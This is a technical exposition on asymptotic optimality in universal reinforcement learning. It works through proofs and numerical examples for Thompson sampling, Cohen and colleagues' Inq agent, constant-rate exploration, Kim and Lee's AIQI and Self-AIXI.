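Leike explains the idea by dividing the hypotheses into three groups. Some have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment μ, so acting on them does no harm. Others overestimate the rewards the agent can get in μ. Acting on one of these brings lower rewards than it predicts, so its weight falls. The rest underestimate the rewards the agent can get. Acting on these may never expose the error, for example when the agent goes left because it assumes that going right gives 0 reward. But the agent sometimes samples μ, and then it gets more reward than these hypotheses predict.

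In a stochastic environment, low rewards may just be bad luck, so the formal proof takes a different route. It has four steps:

1. *The true environment keeps its weight.* With probability 1, all the posterior weights converge, and the weight of μ converges to a positive number. Nearly all the weight ends up on a finite set of surviving hypotheses, each of which keeps at least some positive weight w.
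2. *Predictions converge on what the agent does.* A Bayesian learner comes to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly, and here that policy includes the random draws. Every surviving hypothesis therefore ends up giving almost the same forecast of the agent's future as μ does.
3. *The optimal policy of each surviving hypothesis counts as something the agent does.* The agent adopts that policy with probability at least w. If ρ and μ disagreed by an amount d about the probability of some outcome under it, their forecasts of the agent's actual future would disagree by at least w·d. Since the second disagreement shrinks to zero, d does too. For example, if w = 0.05 and the forecasts of the agent's future agree to within 0.001, then ρ and μ agree to within 0.02 about that policy. The agent may also draw the same hypothesis several times in a row, so the argument extends beyond one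 horizon.
4. *Surviving hypotheses therefore recommend good policies.* Let π_μ and π_ρ be the policies that are optimal in μ and in ρ, and suppose that μ and ρ agree to within a on the value of each. Then

V_μ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_μ) + a ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + a ≤ V_μ(π_ρ) + 2a

The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. An agent that draws ρ thus follows a policy whose value in μ is within 2a of the best. The chance of drawing a hypothesis that does not survive tends to zero, and so does the expected gap.

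The agent need not identify μ. A surviving hypothesis can remain wrong about actions that no surviving hypothesis recommends.

### The steps between draws

Step 3 works at the moment of a draw. The published proof also applies it to the steps between draws, where it can fail. Once the agent's actions show that it is following π_ρ, it has no chance of following a different policy until the next draw.

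A class of only two environments, μ and ρ, shows that this matters. At each draw, the agent must enter room A or room B, and most steps in either room give a reward of 1/2. In μ, entering A gives slightly more reward than entering B, and in ρ slightly less. This difference shrinks so fast from draw to draw that the agent never gathers enough evidence to rule out ρ. Late in each stay in B, a button appears. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 until the next draw in μ, and 0 in ρ. As ε_t falls, the time between draws grows, and the button can appear late enough that its discounted value at the time of the draw is smaller than the difference between the rooms.

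The agent never enters B after drawing μ, and after drawing ρ it enters B but never presses the button. The probability of drawing ρ does not tend to zero, so the expected gap keeps returning to a positive level at the steps where the button appears.

Keeping ε fixed, for example at 0.1, solves the problem. At every step before the next draw, more than a tenth of the weight that remained at the last draw still remains, so an expected gap of g at such a step implies an expected gap of more than g/10 at the last draw, where the proof applies. With this change, the theorem holds for every countable class and every discount function. The examples below use ε = 0.1.

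### Why the horizon does not matter

Under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), an agent that draws at step t follows the result for 9t steps. It therefore draws at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, or seven times in the first million steps. The rarity of draws does not affect the proof, which relies on the probability of a bad draw, not on how long the agent follows it.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discount function. The two theorems are compatible because Thompson sampling randomises and because optimality in mean requires a different kind of convergence from weak optimality. The environments from the 2011 proof illustrate both differences. In μ, going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1/4. In ν_T, going down gives a reward of 1 once the agent has kept going down from some step t ≥ T until step 2t.

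Suppose the agent's class contains only μ and the environments ν_T, and μ is the true environment. An agent that draws μ goes up, and one that draws a ν_T with T ≤ t goes down from t until the next draw at 10t. This long trial rules out every ν_T with T ≤ t, which makes another trial less likely. But the chance of drawing one of the remaining ν_T does not fall again until the next trial, so another trial eventually happens with probability 1.

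The agent is unlikely to be in a trial at any given late step, so the expected gap tends to zero. But within a single run, each trial takes up nine tenths of the steps so far and brings the average gap back to about 0.1. The agent is therefore optimal in mean but not weakly optimal in this class.

### A test that the agent always finishes

Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, even under geometric discounting. Their Example 6 has two actions, α and β. In the environment ν_∞, taking β in the starting state always gives a reward of 1/2, while taking α gives 0 and leads to a second state. In that state, β gives 0 and returns the agent to the start, while another α leads to a longer stretch without reward. For each k, the environment ν_k is identical except that, after step k, taking α twice unlocks a higher reward.

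Suppose the true environment is ν_∞. Until the agent takes α twice, it cannot rule out the ν_k with k later than its last test, so it keeps a constant chance of drawing one whose optimal policy runs the test. It therefore repeats the test infinitely often with probability 1.

After the first α, the best choice is to turn back. This costs one more step without reward and has a value of γ/2. But every hypothesis whose optimal policy starts the test also finishes it, and the agent is committed to the policy it has drawn. The second α is therefore certain, and the agent's value is at most γ²/2. Its gap is at least

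γ/2 − γ²/2 = (γ − γ²)/2

With γ = 0.9, the two values are 0.45 and 0.405, so the gap is at least 0.045. A gap this large occurs infinitely often, so the gap does not tend to zero with probability 1. It does tend to zero at the draws, because the chance of drawing a hypothesis that calls for the test keeps falling.

### Weak optimality and redrawing at every step

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. The long trials above show that it is not always weakly optimal when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

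Under geometric discounting with a fixed ε, the proof can be extended to show that Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, so Cohen and colleagues are right to call it that in this case. The posterior weights and the forecasts converge in practically every run, not just on average, so the gap at the draws also tends to zero in practically every run. Harmful draws become less likely over time, and each lasts the same number of steps, so by the law of large numbers they take up a vanishing share of the time.

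Leike and colleagues also expected that, under strong assumptions about the discount function, an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step could achieve strong optimality. In Example 6, such an agent would draw again after the first α and would probably turn back.

The four-step proof supports their expectation for geometric discounting. If the agent redraws at every step, it is never committed to an earlier draw. A surviving hypothesis of weight w is still drawn at all of the next h steps with a probability of at least about w^h, which stays above zero as long as h is fixed. Step 3 of the proof therefore still works, but the probability can be tiny. With w = 0.05 and h = 22, w^h is about 10^(−29), which illustrates why Leike calls redrawing at every step very inefficient in practice. If the horizon grows without limit, w^h tends to zero and the argument fails.

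Published results on redrawing at every step cover narrower settings. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proved in 2010 that the agent's action probabilities converge to the optimal ones, but only for finite classes and under strong technical assumptions. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) studies decision processes in which the agent observes the state but does not know a parameter with finitely many possible values. It proves that the expected gap shrinks exponentially and, under mild further conditions, that the gap itself tends to zero with probability 1.

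Their agent also becomes certain of the true parameter, which can't be expected of a learner in a general environment. They assume that the process can reach every part of the state space whatever the agent does, which rules out traps. They also assume that observations are informative enough to distinguish the parameter values.

### What the agent explores

BayesExp explores even parts of the environment it already knows give low rewards. Leike and colleagues consider this more exploration than reinforcement learning needs. Thompson sampling takes an action only if it belongs to the optimal policy for some hypothesis the agent still considers possible.

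However, Thompson sampling can ignore useful information. Suppose an agent could pay a small fee to read a sign that says which of many arms is best. Under each hypothesis, the agent already knows the best arm, so it has no reason to pay and never reads the sign. Leike and colleagues cite work by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on bandits with this problem, in which the most efficient way to learn uses clearly suboptimal actions.

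Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains for an agent that discounts the future. In an example from Leike, a bandit has a safe arm that gives slightly less than the maximum reward, one unknown arm that gives the maximum, and other arms that give nothing. Suppose the safe arm gives 0.99, there are 100 other arms, and γ = 0.9. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe arm forever and loses 0.01 per step compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling never uses the safe arm, because it is not the best arm under any hypothesis. It tries the others for 22 steps each and spends about 1,100 steps without reward on average before it finds the right one. It needs about 109,000 steps to catch up with the Bayesian agent in total reward.

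The theorem also applies to games, because each player can treat the others as part of its environment. For the theorem to hold, each player's class must contain the environment that the others create, which is difficult to arrange when the others are learning too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class that is large enough, and shows that players who use Thompson sampling in an unknown computable multi-agent environment converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

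## How a randomised agent achieves strong optimality

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because each draw commits the agent to many steps of behaviour. An agent that decides at every step whether to explore avoids this problem, but it can complete a long experiment only through a series of separate random choices. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues constructed an agent of this kind that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, as long as its horizon is bounded.

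### How quickly exploration can fade

The up/down environments show what such an agent has to balance. In μ, going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A dig is m down actions in a row. In ν_T, going down gives 1 once the agent has completed a dig that began at step T or later.

Suppose the agent goes down with probability p_t at step t, independently each time, and p_t never increases. If the agent ever receives a reward of 1, it goes down forever. Under geometric discounting, this agent is strongly optimal in μ and every ν_T exactly when two conditions hold:

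- p_t tends to zero. The gap in μ is at most p_t/2 and at least (1 − γ)·p_t/2, so it vanishes only if p_t does.
- The sum of p_t^m over all steps is infinite. The probability that a run of m down actions begins at step t is roughly p_t^m. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, such runs keep occurring forever if the sum is infinite, and they stop if it is finite.

The table gives the expected number of such runs that begin after step 1,000.

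| | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_t = 1/t | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000000003 |
| p_t = t^(−1/3) | infinite | infinite | about 0.3 |
| p_t = 1/ln t | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With p_t = 1/t, the agent goes down infinitely often, but after step 1,000 it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of ever doing so twice in a row.

The probability t^(−1/3) is high enough for γ = 0.9, where a dig takes three steps, but too low for γ = 0.99, where a dig takes 29. Even with γ = 0.9, other computable environments may reward only a longer run, so the sum of p_t^m must be infinite for every m.

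The schedule 1/ln t meets this requirement. Any power of ln t grows more slowly than t, so (1/ln t)^m eventually exceeds 1/t, whose sum is infinite. The drawback is that the bound on the gap in μ shrinks slowly. It is still 0.036 after a million steps, and it halves only when t is squared. Digs are also rare. With γ = 0.99, the expected number of digs reaches 1 only near step 10^62.

### Opportunities that a schedule misses

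Even if runs of every length keep occurring, they may occur at the wrong times. Suppose a button works only if the agent presses it twice in a row, starting at a step that is a power of two. With p_t = 1/ln t, the agent makes the right two presses at step 2^k with a probability of about 2.1/k². These probabilities sum to about 0.2 over all powers of two after 1,024, so from then on the agent has at least an 80% chance of never finding out that the button works.

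A schedule that falls more slowly would find this button but, as with single presses, it would miss rarer opportunities. Because a schedule depends only on the time, the agent explores equally often at steps where it could learn something important and at nearby steps where it could learn nothing.

### Exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), keeps a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments. On most steps it takes the action that maximises expected reward under the mixture, as AIXI would. On the other steps it takes a step of an "expedition".

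An m-step expedition is a plan for m consecutive steps that specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations and rewards. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the largest expected information gain. This way of choosing experiments comes from Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter's 2013 Knowledge Seeking Agent, whose only goal is to learn.

At each step, Inq can start a new expedition or take the next step of one that began earlier. For each m there are m candidates, with starting points from the present step back to m − 1 steps ago. Inq takes the action that a given candidate prescribes with probability

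min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × the expedition's expected information gain}

where η is a fixed positive constant and the gain is the one expected when the expedition began.

The limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)) on each candidate's probability keeps the total from exceeding 1. Together, the m candidates of length m get at most 1/(m(m + 1)), which is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for two-step ones and 1/12 for three-step ones. Over all lengths, these maximums add up to 1.

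Inq catches rare opportunities because it explores according to expected information gain. In the example of the button that works only at powers of two, suppose that η = 1 and that Inq would expect a gain of 0.01 from a double press at each of those steps. It then makes the two presses with a probability of at least 0.01² = 0.0001 each time, whether the step is 1,024 or 2^1,000. These probabilities sum to infinity, so Inq can't miss the opportunity forever. The probability falls only as Inq expects to learn less from another attempt.

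Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. If it had to finish every expedition it started, its value would drop each time it started a long one, as happens with Thompson sampling. To complete an expedition with three steps, Inq has to choose it at random three separate times. If the expected gain is 0.01 and η = 1, the guaranteed chance of this is only one in a million, and Cohen and colleagues admit that this may seem inefficient.

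The older expeditions must remain available for a similar reason. After two steps of a three-step expedition, the most informative new expedition may begin with a different action. If Inq considered only new expeditions, it might have no chance of completing the old one, and then the proof would fail.

Cohen and colleagues find this a very human way to gather information. People get distracted by things they could learn about, even if they can't see how the knowledge would help them, and they are less inclined to pursue something if learning about it would take a long project.

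### Why the gap tends to zero

The proof requires a prior with finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues therefore give an environment whose shortest program has K bits a weight proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K), for some ε > 0. This weight falls slightly faster with K than AIXI's usual 2^(−K). The proof also works for any other countable class of environments that contains the true environment μ, as long as the prior has finite entropy. The proof has four steps.

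1. *There is only a finite amount to learn.* For a fixed length m, let ρ_t be the probability with which Inq takes the first step of a new m-step expedition at step t. The probability stays the same for each later step of that expedition, so Inq completes it with a probability of at least ρ_t^m. By the formula above, the expedition's expected information gain is at least ρ_t/η. Inq therefore expects to gain at least ρ_t^(m+1)/η over these m steps. Its expected gain over its whole life cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. Windows of m steps that begin at t, t + m, t + 2m and so on do not overlap, and m such series cover every starting point. Under Inq's own beliefs, the expected sum of ρ_t^(m+1) is thus at most m·η times the entropy. In the true environment it can be larger by a factor of at most 1/w(μ):

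 E[ρ_1^(m+1) + ρ_2^(m+1) + …] ≤ m·η·(entropy of the prior)/w(μ)

 The sum is therefore finite with probability 1, and ρ_t tends to zero.

2. *The total probability of exploring tends to zero.* All the expeditions of 100 steps or more have a combined probability of at most 1/100 at any time. There are only finitely many lengths below 100, and the probability for each of them tends to zero. The same argument works with any other number in place of 100.

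3. *Predictions become accurate for every plan.* As with BayesExp, the mixture predicts the outcome of a plan well if the plan's expected information gain is small. If μ and the mixture disagree by d about the probability of some outcome of an m-step plan, the plan's expected gain is at least w_t(μ)·d², where w_t(μ) is the agent's current belief in μ. The most informative expedition gains at least as much. With probability 1, w_t(μ) stays above some positive number, so if a disagreement of size d kept returning, ρ_t could not tend to zero. This applies to all m-step plans at once, including plans that Inq has no intention of following.

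4. *Accurate predictions lead to nearly optimal behaviour.* Because the horizon is bounded, one fixed m covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight at every time step. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, m is 22. Once the predictions for m steps are accurate, the policy that looks best under the mixture is nearly the best in μ, by the same chain of inequalities as for Thompson sampling. Inq follows this policy unless it explores. If it explores with a probability of 0.001 per step, for example, its chance of exploring within 22 steps is about 2.2%, which lowers its value by at most 0.022. This loss also tends to zero, and ε can be as small as one likes, so the gap tends to zero with probability 1.

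The published version of the last step assumes that the exploration probability stays small whatever happens over the next m steps. An unlikely observation could raise it again by giving Inq new things to learn, but the result still holds. If a bounded quantity tends to zero with probability 1, so does its expected value a fixed number of steps ahead, and only that expected value matters for the gap.

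The first step also gives an idea of how long Inq might take. The prior in the BayesExp example has 2 bits of entropy and gives the tenth environment on its list a weight of 2^(−10). If that environment is the true one, with η = 1 and m = 3, the right-hand side of the inequality is 6,144. Each step at which ρ_t is at its limit of 1/36 adds (1/36)^4 to the sum, so the bound allows up to about 10 billion such steps in expectation. For ten-step expeditions, the limit is 1/1,100, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 5.8 × 10^37 steps. These are only upper bounds, and Inq may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

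### Values and realised returns

A randomised agent's realised return, the reward it goes on to collect in a single run, can behave quite differently from its value, which averages over random choices it has yet to make.

No reward in μ exceeds 1/2, so the "Try Everything" lemma applies and Inq digs infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, its realised return from the start of each dig is at least 0.1355 below the optimal 0.5, however late the dig occurs. The gap in expected return still tends to zero because each dig was very unlikely before it began. Of a million copies of Inq with the same long history, nearly all would go up for the next few steps and a handful would dig, so their average return would be close to 0.5.

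As with the earlier randomised agent, fixing Inq's random choices in advance would turn these shortfalls into gaps, and Inq would no longer be strongly optimal.

In this respect the criterion is weaker than it sounds. In μ, Inq's value converges to the optimal value with probability 1, but Inq still has infinitely many bad stretches, while an agent that knew the environment from the start would have none. The criterion also depends on whether the agent tosses its coins as it goes or reads the results from a list, which no observer could tell from its behaviour.

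Even an informed agent would fail a criterion that ruled out bad stretches altogether. In the bandit where the better arm gives reward 1 with probability 2/3, the optimal policy pulls that arm forever and gets 22 zeros in a row infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, its realised return at the start of such a streak is below 0.1, although its value is always 2/3. Value averages over this kind of bad luck, and it treats the agent's own coin tosses in the same way. Unlike bad luck from the bandit, the agent could avoid bad luck from its own tosses, but only by giving up exploration.

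The share of time that Inq spends in bad stretches also tends to zero. With a bounded horizon, the return from a given step depends almost entirely on a fixed number of later steps. The law of large numbers then implies that the running average of the realised returns approaches the running average of the values. In almost every run, the average shortfall from exploration therefore tends to zero. So if Inq's random choices are fixed in advance, it is still weakly optimal for almost every way of fixing them. Randomness therefore separates strong from weak optimality for an agent with a bounded horizon, although it need not change what the agent does in any given run.

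### A test in grid-worlds

Cohen and colleagues also compared a simplified Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling, using the AIXIjs software. The agents moved around a square grid in which one cell held a dispenser. An agent in that cell received a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They tested the agents on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells and averaged the results over 50 runs.

No computer can run Inq with all computable environments, so the test version used a small class of grid-worlds and gave each one equal prior probability. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating possible futures, and ran 600 simulations per search. The discount factor was γ = 0.99, but the agents planned only six steps ahead, so Inq's expeditions had at most six steps. Cohen and colleagues set η to 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well.

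All three agents performed about equally well on the smaller grid. On the larger one, Inq and BayesExp performed about equally well, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because a Thompson sampling agent often draws a hypothesis that puts the dispenser more than six steps away. The agent then sees no reward within its planning horizon and moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new cells, because they learn something there.

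The comparison is better evidence about short planning than about asymptotic optimality. With γ = 0.99, the next six steps carry less than 6% of the remaining discount weight, and an agent can reach at most 85 of the larger grid's 400 cells in six moves. A Thompson sampling agent that could plan a path across the whole grid would head straight for the dispenser in its hypothesis and explore on the way. Cohen and colleagues note that good exploration in a grid-world only requires visiting new cells. The test therefore lacks the long, rare or unrepeatable experiments that Inq was designed for. It does show that exploring for information can work with a limited planner and a manageable class of environments.

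### Horizons that grow

The first three steps of the proof work for any discount function. The fourth needs a fixed number of steps m that covers nearly all of the remaining discount weight at every time step, and no such m exists if the horizon grows without limit. In that case, it is not enough for predictions to become accurate for every fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose the error in predictions k steps ahead is k/t at time t. For any fixed k, this error tends to zero as t grows, but the error t steps ahead is always 1.

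Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. They also suspect, though only "tenuously", that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

The up/down environments support the suspicion about Inq, at least when its class contains only these environments. Take the discount function γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows like √t, and suppose Inq initially assigns μ a probability of 90%. A dig that begins at step 10,000 takes 58 steps, and Inq learns nothing until it completes one. During the first half of the dig, only expeditions of at least 30 steps are long enough to finish it. Shorter expeditions have an expected gain of zero, so Inq never follows them, and the longer ones have a combined probability of at most 1/30 per step. Maximising reward would not keep Inq digging either, because going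 back up has a higher expected reward until about two thirds of the dig is over.

The chance of getting through the first 29 steps is therefore at most (1/30)^29, or about 10^(−43), and later digs are longer and even less likely. If Inq goes up at step 9,999, the chance that it ever completes a dig after that is below 10^(−39). In the environment ν_10,000, it would almost certainly keep receiving at most 1/2 per step, even though a value of about 3/4 was available.

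But a different randomised agent is strongly optimal in the same environments. It divides time into blocks that are each as long as a dig, and each block into n segments. At the start of each segment in block j, it decides to go down for the whole segment with probability j^(−1/n), and otherwise goes up. So it goes down for all of block j with probability 1/j. These probabilities sum to infinity, so it completes infinitely many digs and unlocks every ν_T.

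If n grows slowly enough, for example like the square root of ln j, the probability of going down in a segment also tends to zero. Each segment's share of the remaining weight becomes negligible, so even an agent that has just begun to go down loses little before its next decision. The gap in μ therefore tends to zero. At step 1,000,000, with n = 3, a segment lasts 192 steps, the agent goes down in about 7% of segments, and its gap is at most about 0.08. The same method works for γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), where the horizon is proportional to the agent's age.

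The environments that defeat every deterministic agent therefore cannot be used to prove that an unbounded horizon rules out strong optimality for randomised agents. But this agent does not refute the conjecture either. It can safely commit itself for a whole segment because going up in μ immediately gives 1/2 again. In other computable environments, 192 steps of exploration might do lasting damage, and an agent that could foresee the damage after the first step would have a large gap.

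Catt repeated the conjecture in 2022, still as an open question. Kim and Lee's 2026 paper counts Inq among the established optimal agents, but it extends its own results only to discount functions that decay faster than geometric ones, so they don't cover growing horizons. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

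## Accepting a fixed shortfall

A strongly optimal agent must reduce its exploration toward zero, but slowly enough that it doesn't miss rare opportunities. An agent that is allowed to stay slightly short of optimal forever can avoid this difficulty by exploring at a constant rate.

A policy is asymptotically ε-optimal in a class if, in every environment of the class, lim sup D_t ≤ ε with probability 1. This means the gap D_t eventually stays below any given number greater than ε. The designer fixes ε first, say at 0.05, and can build the agent for that value. A single agent that met the standard for every ε > 0 would be strongly optimal.

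### Exploring at a constant rate

Suppose an agent has K actions and keeps a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments. At each step, with probability δ, it picks one of the K actions at random, each with the same chance. Otherwise it takes the action AIXI would take from the same history. If its horizon is bounded, the agent is asymptotically ε-optimal in every computable environment, stochastic ones included, and a small enough δ makes ε as small as one likes. The argument is a derivation from standard facts, not a published theorem about this agent:

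1. *The agent may follow any plan.* A plan for m steps prescribes an action for every sequence of observations and rewards. The agent takes each prescribed action with a probability of at least δ/K, so it follows the whole plan with a probability of at least (δ/K)^m.
2. *Its predictions of its own future become accurate.* By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, the largest disagreement between the mixture and the true environment μ about any event in the agent's future tends to zero with probability 1.
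3. *Its predictions for every plan become accurate too.* As with Thompson sampling, a disagreement of d about the outcome of an m-step plan implies a disagreement of at least (δ/K)^m · d about the agent's own future. Since (δ/K)^m is fixed, d must tend to zero.
4. *AIXI's advice becomes nearly optimal.* As in the proof for Inq, let m cover nearly all the remaining discount weight. The policy that looks best under the mixture is then nearly the best in μ, so the gap that the agent would have if it stopped exploring tends to zero.
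5. *Only the cost of exploring remains.* The agent departs from AIXI's advice within the next m steps with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − δ)^m, so exploring lowers its value by at most that amount plus the small weight on later steps.

Take γ = 0.9, two actions and δ = 0.005. The agent makes a random choice within the next 22 steps with a probability of about 10%. This overstates the loss, because a random action k steps from now can affect only the weight that remains by then, which is 0.9^k. Averaging over the time of the first random action gives a maximum loss of

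δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = 0.005/0.1045 ≈ 0.048

so the agent is asymptotically 0.05-optimal. In the environment where going up pays 1/2 and going down pays 0, its gap is much smaller. Once AIXI's advice is always to go up, the agent goes down with a probability of 0.0025 per step, and its gap is 0.00125 at every step from then on. It never reaches zero.

A constant rate also handles the rare opportunities that a fading schedule misses. The earlier button needs two presses in a row, starting at a power of two. This agent has a one in 160,000 chance of making them at every opportunity, so it eventually succeeds. But on random presses alone, it would need about 160,000 opportunities on average, and the 160,000th comes near step 2^160,000.

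The argument works for any prior that gives μ a positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to badly chosen priors and recommends adding exploration. Under a dogmatic prior, any deviation from a given policy probably ends all reward. Such a prior stops mattering once the agent has deviated by chance and rewards have continued.

Both halves of the argument can fail when the horizon grows. The plans become longer, so (δ/K)^m tends to zero, and the number of random actions within the horizon increases. Under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), an agent at step 10,000 with δ = 0.005 makes about 450 random choices, on average, over the steps that carry 90% of the remaining discount weight. If every wrong action stopped all reward for as many steps as the agent had already taken, the agent would receive no reward on nearly all of its steps.

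For bounded horizons, Inq has no lasting shortfall, so showing that good agents exist doesn't require the weaker standard. The weaker standard does allow a simpler agent, one that doesn't have to work out what it could learn from an experiment.

### Deterministic agents still fail

Kim and Lee cite the 2011 theorem as ruling out asymptotic ε-optimality for deterministic policies whenever ε is below 1/4, but the printed proof excludes only ε below 1/8. It establishes a gap of 1/4 for an agent that eventually stops digging for good, and gaps of only 1/8 for an agent that digs forever.

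A small change to the environments extends the result. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2, and going down stops all reward for 38 steps, whatever the agent does in the meantime. With γ = 0.9, those steps carry 98% of the remaining discount weight, so a deterministic agent that is about to go down has a gap of about 0.49. If it goes down infinitely often, it is not asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 0.49. If it stops going down after some step T, it fails in the unlocking environment where going down after T gives a reward of 1 forever, because it keeps getting 1/2 there. Lengthening the stretch without reward brings the first gap arbitrarily close to 1/2, so no deterministic agent is asymptotically ε-optimal in all computable environments for any ε below 1/2.

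The randomised agent with δ = 0.005 does well in both environments. In the first, its gap is at most about 0.012, because a random step down is always unlikely beforehand. It unlocks the second after about 400 steps on average.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of the world

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all use models of the environment to choose actions. Much of practical reinforcement learning instead learns directly how good each action is, without a model. Kim and Lee's AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) is the first model-free agent with a proof of asymptotic ε-optimality in general environments.

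AIQI predicts a return for each available action, which is the discounted reward it would collect over the next H steps if it took that action now and then kept following its own policy. With probability 1 − δ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action at random. It never simulates the environment or searches through plans.

AIQI predicts returns using a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, which are rules that give the probability of each possible return, given the history and the action. It rounds returns down to multiples of 1/M, so it has only finitely many values to predict.

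The return from a given step is known only H steps later. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and each mixture handles every Nth step. The return from a mixture's previous step is then complete by the time it makes its next prediction.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI meets the criterion defined above, which they call strong asymptotic ε-optimality. For any positive ε, one can choose settings for AIQI that achieve it under geometric discounting. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows δ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104.

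The proof begins much like the derivation for the agent that follows AIXI. AIQI's predictions of its own returns become accurate, and constant exploration extends this accuracy to every situation that a plan of up to N − H steps (38 with the settings above) could lead to. The extra N − H steps between predictions guarantee that no mixture is missing an earlier return at any step of such a plan.

AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted return, so its individual choices become nearly optimal. In the limit, changing any one action and then following AIQI's usual behaviour would improve its value by at most 0.006 on average. Rounding, ignoring rewards after H steps and exploring each contribute 0.002 to this bound.

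This would not be enough if it held only along AIQI's usual path, since the best plan might begin with several steps that AIQI rarely takes. But it holds along every plan of up to 38 steps. For a suitably chosen plan, Kim and Lee show that

gap now ≤ γ · (expected gap one step later on the plan) + one-step gap

Applying this 39 times gives a limit of at most

0.9^39 + 0.006 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^38) ≈ 0.016 + 0.059 = 0.075

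The rest of the 0.1 allowance covers prediction errors, which shrink over time. However, the bound takes effect extremely late. With two actions, the proof requires predictions of the agent's own future accurate to within about 5 × 10^(−130).

AIQI's gap is eventually at most ε in each environment, so the average of the gaps, weighted by a Bayesian agent's current beliefs, is also eventually at most ε. AIXI maximises expected reward under the mixture, and Kim and Lee conclude that AIQI comes within ε of that maximum.

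AIQI depends on having produced its own history. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the right action at every step, 0.2 if its first action is wrong, and 0 if it starts correctly but makes a mistake later. If an earlier policy completed only 10% of the episodes it started correctly, its average reward in those episodes was 0.1. From that history, AIQI would learn to start with a wrong action, although it could complete the task itself. Kim and Lee use this idea to prove that AIQI is not self-optimising.

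### The grain-of-truth condition

The theorem covers only environments for which AIQI's mixtures have a "grain of truth", meaning that each of the N mixtures includes the correct return-predictor. This predictor gives the true probabilities of AIQI's returns in the true environment. AIXI's mixture only has to include the environment, whereas AIQI's returns also depend on its own future actions, which depend on its mixtures.

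Including all computable return-predictors does not guarantee that the correct one is among them. No program can compute a suitable mixture of them all, so AIQI's behaviour may be uncomputable. The probabilities of its returns may then be uncomputable too, even in a simple environment, and no computable return-predictor would be correct.

Kim and Lee's solution uses reflective oracles, which Wyeth and colleagues also use for games. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Normally, a program could make such a device's answer wrong by querying it about the program's own next output and then outputting the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by giving random answers in borderline cases. For the same reason, AIQI must be able to choose at random between actions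 that look equally good.

If the mixtures contain every return-predictor that a program with access to the oracle can estimate, they include the correct one for AIQI in every computable environment, so AIQI is asymptotically ε-optimal in all such environments. Without the oracle, the guarantee holds only in environments where one can show that the mixtures include the correct predictor.

### Self-AIXI and the assumption it no longer needs

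AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI does model its environment, but replaces planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, and updates the policy mixture by observing its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as the policy mixture predicts.

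Catt and colleagues proved, under two assumptions, that Self-AIXI's expected reward under the environment mixture converges to AIXI's, in expectation over the histories Self-AIXI produces. This does not make Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, since AIXI is not. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, point out that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough. But they write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever the true environment has a positive prior weight, a claim that Orseau's theorem contradicts.

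The first assumption is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning that its expected shortfall from AIXI after the worst possible next action is less than 1/γ times its expected shortfall after its own next action. For γ = 0.9, the shortfall after the worst action can be at most about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this second assumption holds except in exotic classes.

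In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives a counterexample called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but it isn't sure it would swim once in the water.

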